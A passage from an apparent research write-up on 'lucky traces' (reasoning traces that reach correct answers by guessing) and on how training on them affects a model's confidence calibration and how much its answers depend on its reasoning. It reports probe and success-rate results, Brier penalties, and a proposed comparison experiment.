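| Trained on success rates | 92% | 51% | 65% |
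| Trained on probe scores for each trace | 91% | 62% | 69% |
| Trained on average probe scores | 91% | 62% | 70% |
| Actual accuracy | 98–99% | 42–46% | 4–7% |

Training made the model much less confident when its answer depended on the order. At an accuracy of 45%, the knowledge-or-guess formula implies that it knew the answer in only 27% of attempts. Even the lowest figure in that column, 51%, is nearly double that. The average from training on success rates was closest to the accuracy, but individual values varied widely between repeated answers. On questions with success rates between 35% and 65%, the Brier penalty was 0.39 for the model trained on success rates and 0.28 for the one trained on probe scores for each trace.

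None of the methods detected consistent mistakes. When the model gave the same wrong answer in every order, its confidence stayed at 65% or more. The probe is also little help in deciding which individual trace to trust. In Xi and colleagues' main experiments, on factual questions with typed answers, the probe ranked right answers above wrong ones to the same question only 65% of the time for Qwen3-14B. A developer could use it to find questions the model can't answer reliably, but not to pick the lucky traces out of a set of right ones.

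### Which effects experiments have tied to luck

None of these experiments trained matched models with and without lucky traces and then compared their faithfulness or confidence. Nyandwi and colleagues' result is the most direct, but it covers all unsound traces, not only those with guessed answers, and it describes the traces rather than a model trained on them. Xi and colleagues tested whether guessing makes success rates unreliable as confidence labels and found that it probably wasn't the main problem.

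Experiments support other effects, but their established causes are not lucky traces. Rewarding only the answer can make a model's answers depend less on its reasoning and leave the model overconfident, and training on traces without doubt can lower accuracy. Lucky traces may contribute to each effect, but the experiments did not isolate them. The rates at which models hedge on right and wrong answers imply that filtering by answer removes expressions of doubt. The claim that lucky traces then make the trained model overconfident is an inference.

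The direct test proposed earlier, which trains one copy of a model on lucky traces and another on sound ones, could also measure these effects. Questions on which the model's answer changes when the options are reordered would be a good source of lucky traces. The developer should leave expressions of doubt in both sets of traces unedited. After training, the developer should compare how much each copy's answers depend on its reasoning, and how closely its confidence on new questions matches its accuracy, both with and without answer options.
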